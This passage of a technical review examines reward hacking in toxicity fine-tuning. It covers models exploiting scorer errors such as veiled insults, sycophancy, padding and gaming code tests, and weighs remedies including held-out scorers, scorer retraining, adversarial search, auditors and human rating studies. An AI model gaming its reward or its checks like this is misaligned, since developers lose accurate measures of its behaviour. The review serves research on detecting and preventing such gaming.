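If a second scorer also finds an improvement, the gain is not mainly due to errors specific to the first, but it could still come from errors the two share. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the scorers are less alike. Toxic-bert and Perspective may have learned the same mistakes about veiled insults and text that mentions minorities, so their agreement is weak evidence in those cases. Agreement between toxic-bert and Gemma is more informative, except about replies that are harmless because they have no real content.

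A study could at least report how much of the gain is private. If both scorers rate the same outputs before and after training, and each gain is divided by that scorer's standard deviation on the starting model's outputs, then

private share ≈ 1 − (held-out gain / training gain)

If training raises toxic-bert's average by 1.2 standard deviations and a held-out scorer's by 0.9, about a quarter of the gain is specific to toxic-bert. The rest could be real improvement, errors the two scorers share, or a mixture. This estimate assumes that the held-out scorer detects toxicity about as well as toxic-bert does. If it is much noisier, its gain will be smaller even when the model has not gamed toxic-bert.

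Wu and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues report gains on the training scorer alone, and Liu and colleagues pair theirs with win rates, so none of the three studies gives the two numbers this calculation needs. The missing measurement would be easy to add, because Toxic-bert is free to download, the continuations already exist, and rating them with a second scorer takes far less computing than the training did.

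## Experiments that retrain the scorer on the model's own outputs

A held-out scorer can show that a model has learned to exploit mistakes in its training scorer, but it doesn't correct those mistakes, so further training will keep exploiting them. Scorer refresh corrects some of them by retraining the scorer on the model's own outputs between stretches of fine-tuning.

1. The developer samples outputs from the current model, because the starting model's outputs no longer resemble what the scorer has to rate.
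2. From these the developer picks outputs that the scorer has probably misjudged, such as those it rates as harmless and a second scorer rates as toxic.
3. Someone or something labels the chosen outputs.
4. The developer retrains the scorer with the new labels.
5. Fine-tuning resumes against the retrained scorer, and after a while the cycle starts again.

Suppose the model has learned to write that a colleague is "a pleasure to work with, as long as you explain everything twice", and the scorer's original training comments contained few similar sentences. If people label a few dozen such sentences as toxic, the retrained scorer should give them a low reward, and training will push the model away from them. In tail-risk fine-tuning, retraining the scorer also moves these sentences into the low-reward tail, where the update can act on them.

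How well retraining works depends partly on the source of the labels. They can come from people, a larger reward model, an LLM judge or a fixed rule, and the scorer learns the mistakes of whichever one the developer uses. The pessimistic method of Xu and colleagues collects no new labels and instead lowers the scores of the best-scoring responses.

The second choice is how often to retrain the scorer. If the gaps between rounds are long, the model's outputs can move far from the scorer's training data. Shorter gaps limit this, but each round then requires new labels for text that is mostly similar to what the scorer was already trained on.

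The third design choice is whether to keep old examples in the scorer's training data. Once a model has stopped writing crude insults, a scorer trained only on its recent outputs gets almost no examples of them and may stop rating them as toxic. The model could then start writing them again.

### Four rounds with a gold scorer

Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining the scorer should add to the true reward but did not run the experiment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with the AlpacaFarm gold scorer that Coste and colleagues had used. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold scorer marked the better one. A new 70-million-parameter training scorer learned from these labels, and PPO then trained the language model against it for 6,000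 steps. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

The first round was ordinary RLHF with a weak KL penalty, and the gold score collapsed below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences whether each new scorer was trained on only the latest comparisons, a fixed-size mixture of old and new ones, or everything collected so far. Training on everything was clearly best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

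Most of the advantage of training the scorer on every round probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, a scorer trained on everything had four times as many comparisons as one trained only on the latest batch. The mixture, which included old examples but was no larger than the latest batch, did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Keeping old examples may matter more for toxicity, because the outputs that fine-tuning removes are the ones the scorer most needs in its training data.

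Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the successive scorers instead of pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter scorers, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters beat using the newest scorer alone. With 160-million-parameter scorers, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round.

The language model's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original supervised model every round was the most robust option. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had gamed its scorer did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous model and that model's own starting point produced steady improvement but did not rescue the runs with the worst gaming. Adding scorer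 refreshes to a single long run, such as the risk-averse schedule of Chaudhary and colleagues, would also mean continuing from the previous model, so the first refresh would have to come before the gaming has gone far.

The gains flattened after three rounds, and some gaming remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking returns, because its bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of refreshes. The second refresh adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The match is only in general shape, though, because their formula describes a model that continues training from one round to the next, while the best version here started over each round. There is also no proof that the process converges. The known guarantees for repeated retraining hold only if a small change in the scorer produces only a small change in the model's outputs, and Wolf and colleagues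 note that PPO does not ensure this.

They measured the remaining gap partly by putting the training scorer's and gold scorer's scores on the same scale and comparing the two distributions. In every round, the distributions drew together and then moved apart again as the model's outputs became less like the labelled data. This comparison can miss errors, because both distributions would be unchanged if the training scorer swapped the scores of a backhanded compliment and a plain sentence.

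The gold scorer both supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so the experiment shows that repeated refreshes bring a scorer closer to the source of its labels but cannot show what happens when that source is wrong.

### Repeated rounds with crowdworkers

In Bai and colleagues' version at Anthropic, people both compared the model's outputs and judged the resulting models. The team had found that their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where the original data held few examples, so they collected new comparisons on the outputs of their latest models, retrained the reward model and fine-tuned again. The new data contained many more high-scoring replies, which should help a reward model tell a good reply from a slightly better one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained only on the original data. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Meta's Llama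 2 project also improved its models with repeated rounds.

The crowdworkers' direct judgments of the models are better evidence than a gold scorer's ratings. They are not fully independent, because crowdworkers also supplied the labels, and anything they tend to miss would affect both. The test also measured helpfulness rather than toxicity. In a toxicity run, the toxic outputs that the scorer misses get high scores, so labelling high-scoring text would find some of them, but they would be a small minority among harmless sentences.

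### Searching for text that fools the scorer

Adversarial training deliberately searches for a scorer's mistakes and adds what it finds to the scorer's training data, which is faster than waiting for the fine-tuned model to find them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to search for responses that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. They tried this on three strong public reward models and checked whether the responses it found were worse than ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge agreed that the reward model had made a mistake.

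| Reward model under test | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The middle row shows a risk of using LLM judges as labellers. People confirmed 83 per cent of the mistakes, but Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24 per cent. The procedure may explain part of the gap, because an LLM judge's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, and people rated only 50 examples per method. But the researchers suspect that the found responses fooled the LLM judges too. A scorer retrained on such a judge's labels would have learned that most of these bad responses were fine.

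The reward models made different mistakes. Skywork gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the user's request, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron to text without punctuation. The examples found for one reward model seldom worked on another. Retraining teaches the scorer not to reward these features. A careful reader would notice any of these flaws at once, but might not notice a veiled insult.

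Bukharin and colleagues retrained the scorer without human labels. They paired each response found by their search with an ordinary response of above-average score and automatically marked the found one as worse. To test this rule, they measured how strongly disagreement between two scorers correlated with a gold scorer's ratings. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. For responses found by the search it was −0.70, which makes large disagreement a fairly good sign of a bad response.

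They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new scorer from scratch, and repeated the search on the new scorer. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse, probably because the examples were too similar. Two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU hours.

The language models trained against the refreshed scorers kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary RLHF. Their best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training was less likely to run too long. In the experiments with real preference data, Llama 3 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-Nemotron reward model judged the results on 128 held-out prompts. The first two had no role in labelling the training data, but Llama-Nemotron is less independent because it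 comes from the same research project as the preference data. People rated only the found examples, not the finished models.

Because the search relies on disagreement between scorers, it cannot find shared errors, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training on altered copies of ordinary text

Researchers can also train a scorer on artificially altered texts. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models and search-ranking models together because both assign scores that someone may want to inflate. During training, they altered copies of existing texts by adding typing errors, swapping words or inserting an irrelevant sentence, and penalised the scorer whenever the altered copy scored higher than the original. The altered texts did not come from a model being fine-tuned, so the study tests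 adversarial training but not repeated retraining on a model's new outputs.

They then searched for edits that would raise a rejected response's score above the preferred one's, with up to 512 rounds of editing. The table gives the success rate against reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Kind of edit | Ordinary reward model | After combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
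| Token swaps chosen with access to the scorer's internals | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Replacement words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The last row is the closest to a reworded insult, and its result hardly changed, although the search needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Training the scorer to give paraphrases similar scores also did little. Training against one kind of edit often failed to protect against another. In particular, training on small edits did not reliably help with inserted sentences. A toxicity scorer retrained on misspelled slurs may therefore be no better at recognising politely worded contempt.

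Tamber and colleagues report that reward models look much more robust when the search for edits is short. A fine-tuning run is a very long search, so a retrained scorer that withstands a short attack may still fail during fine-tuning. On ordinary benchmarks, the combined training left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.9 per cent compared with 63.3.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave modestly better results when fine-tuned against the hardened scorers than against the ordinary ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the answers on 1,774 prompts. With the stronger of two training settings and the smaller KL penalty, it preferred the model trained against the hardened scorer 46.5 per cent of the time and the model trained against the ordinary scorer 42.5 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. With the larger penalty, the figures were 45.8 and 38.9 per cent. The model also drifted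 less from its starting point when trained against the hardened scorers. Gemini was not used to train either scorer, so it counts as an independent judge, although no person checked its verdicts.

### An auditor beside a frozen scorer

Another approach leaves the scorer, a reward model, unchanged and trains a separate network to recognise when a response is exploiting it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call this network the auditor. It is a small classifier that reads the scorer's internal representation of a response instead of the final score, and no people take part in the auditing. A second language model, the hacker, learns to write responses that score well and get past the auditor. The auditor learns to tell responses that people preferred in the original data from hacker outputs that score highly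 but have internal representations unlike those of the preferred responses.

The researchers then freeze the auditor and use it in ordinary RLHF. The model's reward becomes

reward = reward model's score × (auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

where γ sets the severity. In their test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses that the reward model scored about equally, the auditor gave the genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and the others 0.21. With γ = 2, a response at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4 per cent. The formula needs care with scores that can be negative, as toxic-bert's raw scores with the sign reversed apparently are. Multiplying −2 by 0.04 gives −0.08, so a toxic response that both networks recognise would end up with a better reward than before.

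The tests covered three kinds of gaming. The model could give up a correct answer because the user disagreed (sycophancy), make responses longer without improving them (padding), or write code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Summary length in tokens | Code-gaming rate | Hidden code tests passed |
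|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Scorer retrained by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Scorer retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen scorer with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the scorer removed a good part of the gaming, and the auditor removed more while keeping the gains in helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that the model can eventually get around a scorer retrained only once, whereas the auditor checks every response during training. But the auditor is also frozen by then, so the model trains against the product of two fixed networks' outputs and could learn to exploit their weak points in a long enough run. The auditor's advantage more likely comes from using information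 that the score discards. The experiment also retrained the scorer only once, so it doesn't show whether repeated retraining would have worked as well.

Side experiments on the contest between hacker and auditor give some of the few direct measurements of how often to update the auditor and how many old examples to keep. Updating the auditor after every five updates of the hacker led to a final code-gaming rate of 18.4 per cent. Updating it more often, after every three, raised the rate to 24.1 per cent, and updating it less often, after every ten, raised it to 22.2 per cent. The experiments also varied the size of a store of old hacker outputs that the auditor had failed to catch. The code-gaming rate was 25.0 per cent with room for 250 outputs, 18.4 per cent with 1,000 and 18.1 per cent with 2,000. Old examples did help here, probably because the store kept the hardest ones instead of a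 random selection.

The researchers evaluated the trained model with a published sycophancy test, hidden unit tests, GPT-4 as a detector of code gaming, and GPT-4o's choices between the trained model's answers and the starting model's. None of these supplied the reward model's labels. However, the researchers also checked the auditor's good examples against task-specific measures, and if the final tests used the same measures, the evaluation was not completely separate from the training. The paper reports no human ratings.

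Auditors trained on sycophancy detected padding moderately well, and those trained on padding detected sycophancy moderately well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Any combination involving code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A toxicity auditor would therefore probably need its own examples of disguised abuse. The method also treats people's preferences as correct, and Beigi and colleagues say that it may miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If the labellers took backhanded compliments at face value, the auditor would learn to class them as genuine.

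### Rare harmful text

None of these experiments measured whether retraining a scorer made a language model less toxic. Wolf, Bukharin, Tamber and their respective colleagues studied general preference reward, and Bai and colleagues studied helpfulness. The closest result comes from the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, where Bukharin and colleagues' adversarially trained scorer got 85.1 per cent and the ordinary one got 85.4 per cent. Their search had found repetition and gibberish, so there was no reason to expect the retrained scorer to judge safety better.

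*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an older project by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, is closer in subject. The researchers trained a classifier to block any text in which somebody gets injured. They used it to filter a text generator's outputs but did not fine-tune the generator against it. To improve the classifier, they repeatedly attacked it and trained it on the failures. The attacks came from people working unaided, people using a tool that helped them rewrite text, and automatic paraphrases of earlier failures.

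The adversarial training did not reduce the classifier's performance on ordinary inputs. On deliberately hard inputs, it made failures more difficult to find but did not eliminate them. Contractors needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new failure with the tool, and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. The test used the same kinds of attacks that the classifier had trained on, so resistance to unfamiliar attacks may have improved less. Because people searched for the failures, the result does not depend on an automatic judge.

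dmz (2022) concedes in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's project fell short of its original aim, a system that, as far as the team could tell, never let an injury through. A failure every 26 minutes would be rare for a single attacker, but fine-tuning samples a great deal of text and reinforces whatever scores well.

Accuracy on hard inputs has to be reported separately from accuracy on a normal test set because a normal test set contains hardly any hard inputs. If one output in a thousand is a veiled insult, catching all of them instead of none raises overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which ordinary variation between test sets would hide. Unchanged accuracy on a normal test set therefore doesn't show whether retraining the classifier helped on hard inputs.

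Ziegler and colleagues could also set the threshold so cautiously that the classifier blocked anything doubtful, without much loss in the quality of the text that got through. Such caution does less harm in a filter than in a training scorer, because the generator can replace a harmless sentence that a filter blocks, whereas training with an overcautious scorer teaches the model to avoid harmless sentences too.

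### Why a refreshed scorer cannot certify the model

An invented example shows both the value and the limit of retraining the scorer on the model's own outputs. A model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are backhanded compliments and 10 are insults in a coded slang that few readers know. The training scorer rates all 1,000 as non-toxic. The developer can pay for 100 labels. A random 100 would include only about three of the 30 toxic outputs, so the developer has an LLM judge pick the 100 most suspicious ones instead. The judge can detect the backhanded compliments but not the slang, so it picks all 20 compliments and, by luck, perhaps one coded insult.

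If the judge also labels the data, it marks the coded insult as harmless, and retraining teaches the scorer a mistake it previously made only by default. If people who know the slang label the data, they mark the insult correctly, though one example may not be enough to fix the scorer's mistake. Either way, further fine-tuning can remove the 20 compliments, reducing the number of toxic outputs from 30 to 10, which is a large and real improvement.

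The retrained scorer, however, passes all 1,000 outputs, and so does the judge. Their agreement adds almost no evidence, because the judge chose the examples used to retrain the scorer. Once a scorer has selected or labelled outputs for retraining, it is part of training and no longer held out. Measuring the result requires a scorer or a group of readers that took no part in any round. Holding back some of each round's labels for testing takes less work, but like the split-data test of Bai and colleagues, it cannot detect errors in the labels themselves.

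The model then trains against the retrained scorer and finds whatever mistakes are left, and perhaps some that the retraining introduced. The new scorer's score on the finished model is therefore open to gaming, just as the first scorer's was. Wolf and colleagues still found gaming after four rounds, which shows that the problem does not go away by itself.

The search of Bukharin and colleagues adds only responses that the scorer rated too highly, and the auditor of Beigi and colleagues only penalises responses. Neither corrects false alarms, which is a particular weakness for tail-risk fine-tuning. A scorer that marks down "I'm such an idiot, I locked myself out again" will still do so after any number of these refreshes, and may become stricter. Once real abuse is rare, most of what the scorer flags is false alarms, as in the earlier example with about 54 flagged outputs. People could read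 all 54 in under an hour, and labelling them would correct the part of the scorer's behaviour that CVaR training uses most.

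## Studies in which people rated the outputs

The errors people find in a scorer's judgments depend on which outputs they read. They can correct its false alarms by reading the outputs it flags. Toxic outputs it misses are harder to find, because they are scattered among the far larger number it doesn't flag.

### Choosing which outputs to read

Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 100,000 continuations. The training scorer flags 200 as toxic, and 60 of those are. It also misses 200 toxic outputs among the other 99,800. In total, 260 outputs are toxic, a true rate of 0.26 per cent.

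The simplest audit is to have people read all 200 flagged outputs. They find 60 toxic ones, and a developer who stops there reports a rate of 0.06 per cent, less than a quarter of the true rate. The other 140 are false alarms, which are useful for correcting the scorer. The readers can't find toxic outputs that the scorer missed, because those weren't flagged.

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. A sample of 1,000 contains two toxic outputs on average but has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none, so a clean sample is weak evidence. If readers find nothing toxic in n outputs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the toxic rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 outputs that is 0.3 per cent, or about 300 missed outputs, more than the 200 that exist. Halving the limit requires reading twice as many outputs.

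A held-out scorer can make the reading more productive. Suppose it picks out the 2,000 unflagged outputs that it considers most toxic, and these contain 120 of the 200 missed ones. Reading 300 of the 2,000 at random turns up about 18 toxic outputs. The developer can spend the remaining 700 readings on the 97,800 outputs that neither scorer picked. To get a rate for the whole collection, the developer weights each group by how thinly the readers sampled it:

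estimated number of toxic outputs = sum over groups of N · t / n

where N is the number of outputs in a group, n the number that people read, and t the number they judged toxic.

| Group | Outputs | Truly toxic | Read | Toxic outputs found, on average | Outputs each reading stands for | Estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the training scorer | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
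| Picked only by the held-out scorer | 2,000 | 120 | 300 | 18 | 6.7 | 120 |
| Picked by neither | 97,800 | 80 | 700 | 0.6 | 140 | 80 |

On average, the estimate equals the correct value, 260. Without the weights, the developer would count about 79 toxic outputs among 1,200 readings and report 6.5 per cent, which is 25 times the true rate.

A single audit will usually give the wrong total. More than half the time, readers find no toxic output in the last group, and the estimated total is about 180. If they find one, it counts as 140, and the estimate rises to about 320. The standard error of the total is about 110 outputs, compared with about 140 if all 1,000 readings of unflagged outputs had gone to a plain random sample. The held-out scorer therefore makes the estimated rate only a little more precise. Its main benefit is that readers see about 18 missed toxic outputs instead of two, enough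 to notice a pattern, such as many of them being backhanded compliments.

Errors that both scorers make end up in the last group, where people can find them only by reading a random sample. They would have to read about 3,600 outputs from that group to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of its 80 toxic outputs.

People who read only the outputs that the training scorer rates most toxic will find its false alarms but not the toxic outputs it scored low. This matters especially after tail-risk fine-tuning, which leaves those low-scored outputs out of the update.

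### Three ways of detoxifying one model

The most thorough study in which people rated the outputs of detoxified language models is DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The researchers started from a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and reduced its toxicity in three ways.

- They trained the model again from scratch after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.
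- They filtered the model's outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the least toxic of the four if none did. They trained this classifier on a different set of labelled comments, so that Perspective would not be both the filter and the test.
- They used an existing method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), in which a small classifier reads the model's internal state and nudges it towards less toxic text as it writes.

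The three methods did extremely well on the automatic measures. For harmless prompts, output filtering alone cut the toxicity probability from 44 to 5 per cent, and all three methods together cut it to 1 per cent. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87 to 8 per cent. Because these figures were so low, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvement on an imperfect classifier would mean anything, so they had people rate the outputs.

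The researchers prepared 300 outputs for each version of the model, and at least three people from a pool of 49 annotators rated each output. The annotators saw the prompt and the continuation but judged only whether the continuation added toxicity. For example, if the prompt insulted a people and the continuation praised their folk songs, the continuation counted as non-toxic. Annotators could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

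A random sample of 300 outputs from a detoxified model would have included very few with high scores. So the researchers sorted outputs into four bands by the Perspective score of the prompt and continuation together, and drew 35 per cent of each sample from scores below 0.25, 35 per cent from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15 per cent from each of the two bands above. They then weighted the ratings to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if 1 per cent of a model's outputs scored above 0.75 but 15 per cent of the sample did, each rating from that band would get a weight of one-fifteenth. Even with this method, they sometimes ran out of outputs to rate. The model with all three interventions had only three in the top band.

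Human raters broadly agreed with the classifier that the interventions made the model less toxic. Their average toxicity ratings fell under the various interventions, and the versions with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human ratings too. For the original model, the higher an output's Perspective score, the more likely people were to call it toxic. The raters also found the detoxified text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt as the original model's, with differences of at most 4 percentage points. For the PPLM versions, this was partly because a separate filter removed repetitive outputs before anyone rated them.

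### The outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75

Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most outputs in this range were false positives. A description of an India pale ale scored 0.90, an advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, and a blurb for a course in double bass and bassoon scored 0.95.

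In the top band, the correlation between people's ratings and Perspective's scores also fell sharply. For outputs that followed toxic prompts, it was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. For outputs that followed harmless prompts, it fell from −0.11 to −0.33. These figures are based on at most a few dozen outputs each, so the exact values mean little. In the lowest band, the correlation rose after filtering, from 0.32 to 0.59 for toxic prompts and from 0.28 to 0.38 for harmless ones.

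Many of the false alarms mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of the original model's outputs and in 4.1 per cent of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of the outputs scored above 0.5. For "muslim" the share rose from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms, 34 per cent toxic and 34 per cent unclear. Further training to lower this model's score would therefore often penalise the word "gay", and perhaps a third of the penalised outputs would be toxic.

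Perspective also gave misleading scores for the model's responses to different dialects. The researchers prompted the original and the filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in English associated with white speakers. After filtering, Perspective still flagged a toxic continuation for 22 per cent of the African-American English prompts and 14 per cent of the others. People who rated 100 outputs per model and dialect found no such difference. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the other tweets, with standard errors of up to 0.04.

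### Why the false alarms are not proof of gaming

The false alarms behind the collapse above 0.75 make the model look more toxic than it is, whereas exploiting the scorer would make it look less toxic. A real reduction in toxicity is enough to explain them, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged outputs as real abuse becomes rare.

The interventions also gave the model little opportunity to game Perspective, because none of them used reinforcement learning to reward wordings that Perspective missed. Filtering the training data might have left the model with a larger share of disguised abuse, since the filter removes only abuse that Perspective can detect. Such abuse would have low scores, and Welbl and colleagues drew only about 105 outputs per model from the lowest band. Even if raters had found none of them toxic, the true rate of toxic outputs in that band could still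 have been as high as 3 per cent.

Comparing the two classifiers' overall correlations with human ratings gives a rough test of whether filtering taught the model to exploit errors specific to one of them. If it had, that classifier's agreement with people should have fallen more than the other's.

| Version of the model | Correlation of people with Perspective | Correlation of people with the BERT classifier |
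|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered with the BERT classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The second row fits this prediction, since Perspective did the filtering and its agreement with the human ratings fell more. The third row contradicts it, since the BERT classifier did the filtering but Perspective's agreement fell. People rated different outputs for each version, so some of the variation is noise. Together, the correlations are no evidence of gaming in either direction.

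This study does provide evidence of one kind of gaming, which is lowering the score by avoiding harmless topics. Human raters can't detect this from the outputs, because they don't see what the model no longer writes. Welbl and colleagues instead measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on fixed texts written by people. Heavy filtering raised the loss by 34 per cent on the most toxic documents, as intended, but it also raised the loss on harmless Wikipedia sentences, and more for those about actresses than for those about actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the original model had its lowest loss on them. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on those in white-associated English. The filtered model had become worse at writing about some groups and in some dialects, which probably explains part of its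 better toxicity score.

A small loss doesn't rule this out, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. If a filter always accepts a rejected text with at least some tiny probability ε, then on a document of n tokens it raises the loss per token by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and n = 100, a filter that blocked nearly every text about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token passage by at most 0.18 per token, about as much as the heaviest data filtering raised it on the least toxic documents. Counting how often the model mentions a group before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test.

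### A method that did not optimise a toxicity score

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues at Apple (2024) introduced AURA, a method that weakens the individual neurons in a trained model whose activity best separates toxic from non-toxic comments in a Jigsaw dataset. The better a neuron separates the two, the more AURA weakens it. They measured its effect with a public classifier that also learned from Jigsaw's comments. Because the method and the classifier may share errors, people's judgements were a more independent check.

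For each of seven models, the researchers randomly selected 50 toxic and 50 harmless prompts and generated a continuation of each with and without AURA. Five people from a pool of 108 compared each pair for toxicity and for how well the text followed from the prompt. On average, raters judged the AURA continuation less toxic in 35 per cent of comparisons, the original less toxic in 14 per cent, and the two equally toxic in 51 per cent.

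| Model | Automatic toxicity reduced by a factor of | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | AURA less coherent | Original less coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 37% | 12% | 39% | 10% |
| Falcon-7B | 2.1 | 44% | 10% | 23% | 8% |
| MPT-7B | 1.8 | 36% | 12% | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.7 | 37% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| Falcon-40B | 1.6 | 34% | 15% | 28% | 14% |
| MPT-30B | 1.6 | 31% | 13% | 22% | 16% |
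| GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 28% | 23% | 30% | 29% |

Models with larger reductions in classifier-measured toxicity also tended to have wider margins in the human ratings, and GPT-2 XL had the smallest of both. This is decent evidence that the classifier's ranking reflected real differences in toxicity here. The agreement is also expected, since AURA never adjusts a model to improve its classifier score and so never searches for the classifier's mistakes.

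Suau and colleagues describe AURA's continuations as about twice less toxic according to people, but raters recorded only which text was less toxic, not by how much. They also mark all seven toxicity results as statistically significant. But their published test values match a test of whether the three possible answers were equally common, which they were not, since about half were "equal". For GPT-2 XL, chance could easily produce the margin of 28 to 23. Because they drew the prompts at random, with no extra weight on rare bad outputs, the study measures how the typical continuation changed and gives little evidence about the rare bad ones.

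People also noticed a loss of coherence that perplexity understated. AURA raised the perplexity of MPT-7B on a fixed set of Wikipedia passages only from 5.98 to 6.32, but people found the modified model's continuations less coherent than the original's in 34 per cent of comparisons and more coherent in 15 per cent. For Llama 2, they found the modified model's continuations less coherent in half of comparisons and more coherent in 7 per cent.

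### Systems that did optimise the score

The clearest case of people catching systems that gamed an automatic scorer comes from a competition to detoxify Russian sentences while keeping their meaning. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) scored the systems automatically and then had crowdworkers rate them. The automatic score for each sentence multiplied a toxicity classifier's output, the similarity in meaning to the original, and a fluency classifier's output. The human score was 1 only if people found the sentence non-toxic, faithful to the original and no less fluent than it.

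Some competitors used the automatic score to build their systems. One team added artificial sentences to its training data, choosing those with the highest automatic scores. Another had its model write 20 candidates for each sentence and submitted the one with the best combined score, which is best-of-n selection against the scorer used in the test. All figures in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

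| System | Non-toxic, by the classifier | Non-toxic, by people | Combined automatic score | Combined human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by people | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Organisers' baseline, fine-tuned on such rewrites | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Larger version of the baseline, best of 20 by the automatic score | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Model trained on high-scoring artificial sentences | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
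| Input left unchanged | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The system trained on artificial sentences ranked first in the automatic evaluation but last in the human one, below leaving the text unchanged. The classifier labelled 97 per cent of its output harmless, while people judged only 25 per cent harmless. Rewrites by people ranked first in the human evaluation but eleventh of fifteen in the automatic one.

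The best-of-20 system is the more instructive of the two because a developer could build it in good faith. It scored 0.22 higher than the baseline on the combined automatic score but did no better in the human evaluation. Its classifier score for non-toxicity rose by 0.15, while its human rating for non-toxicity fell by 0.06. The best-of-20 system and the baseline also differ in model size, so the selection may not explain the whole gap, but a larger model would not normally be expected to write more toxic rewrites.

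Logacheva and colleagues also compared the classifier's judgments with people's sentence by sentence. Agreement was best for two simple systems that deleted or replaced toxic words, and worst for the rewrites by people and for the system built on artificial sentences. They conclude that automatic scores are least reliable for the better systems. For toxicity fine-tuning, this implies that the classifier score is probably trustworthy early in training, when the model is mostly dropping swearwords, but less so later, when only subtler differences are left and the developer is deciding whether to stop.

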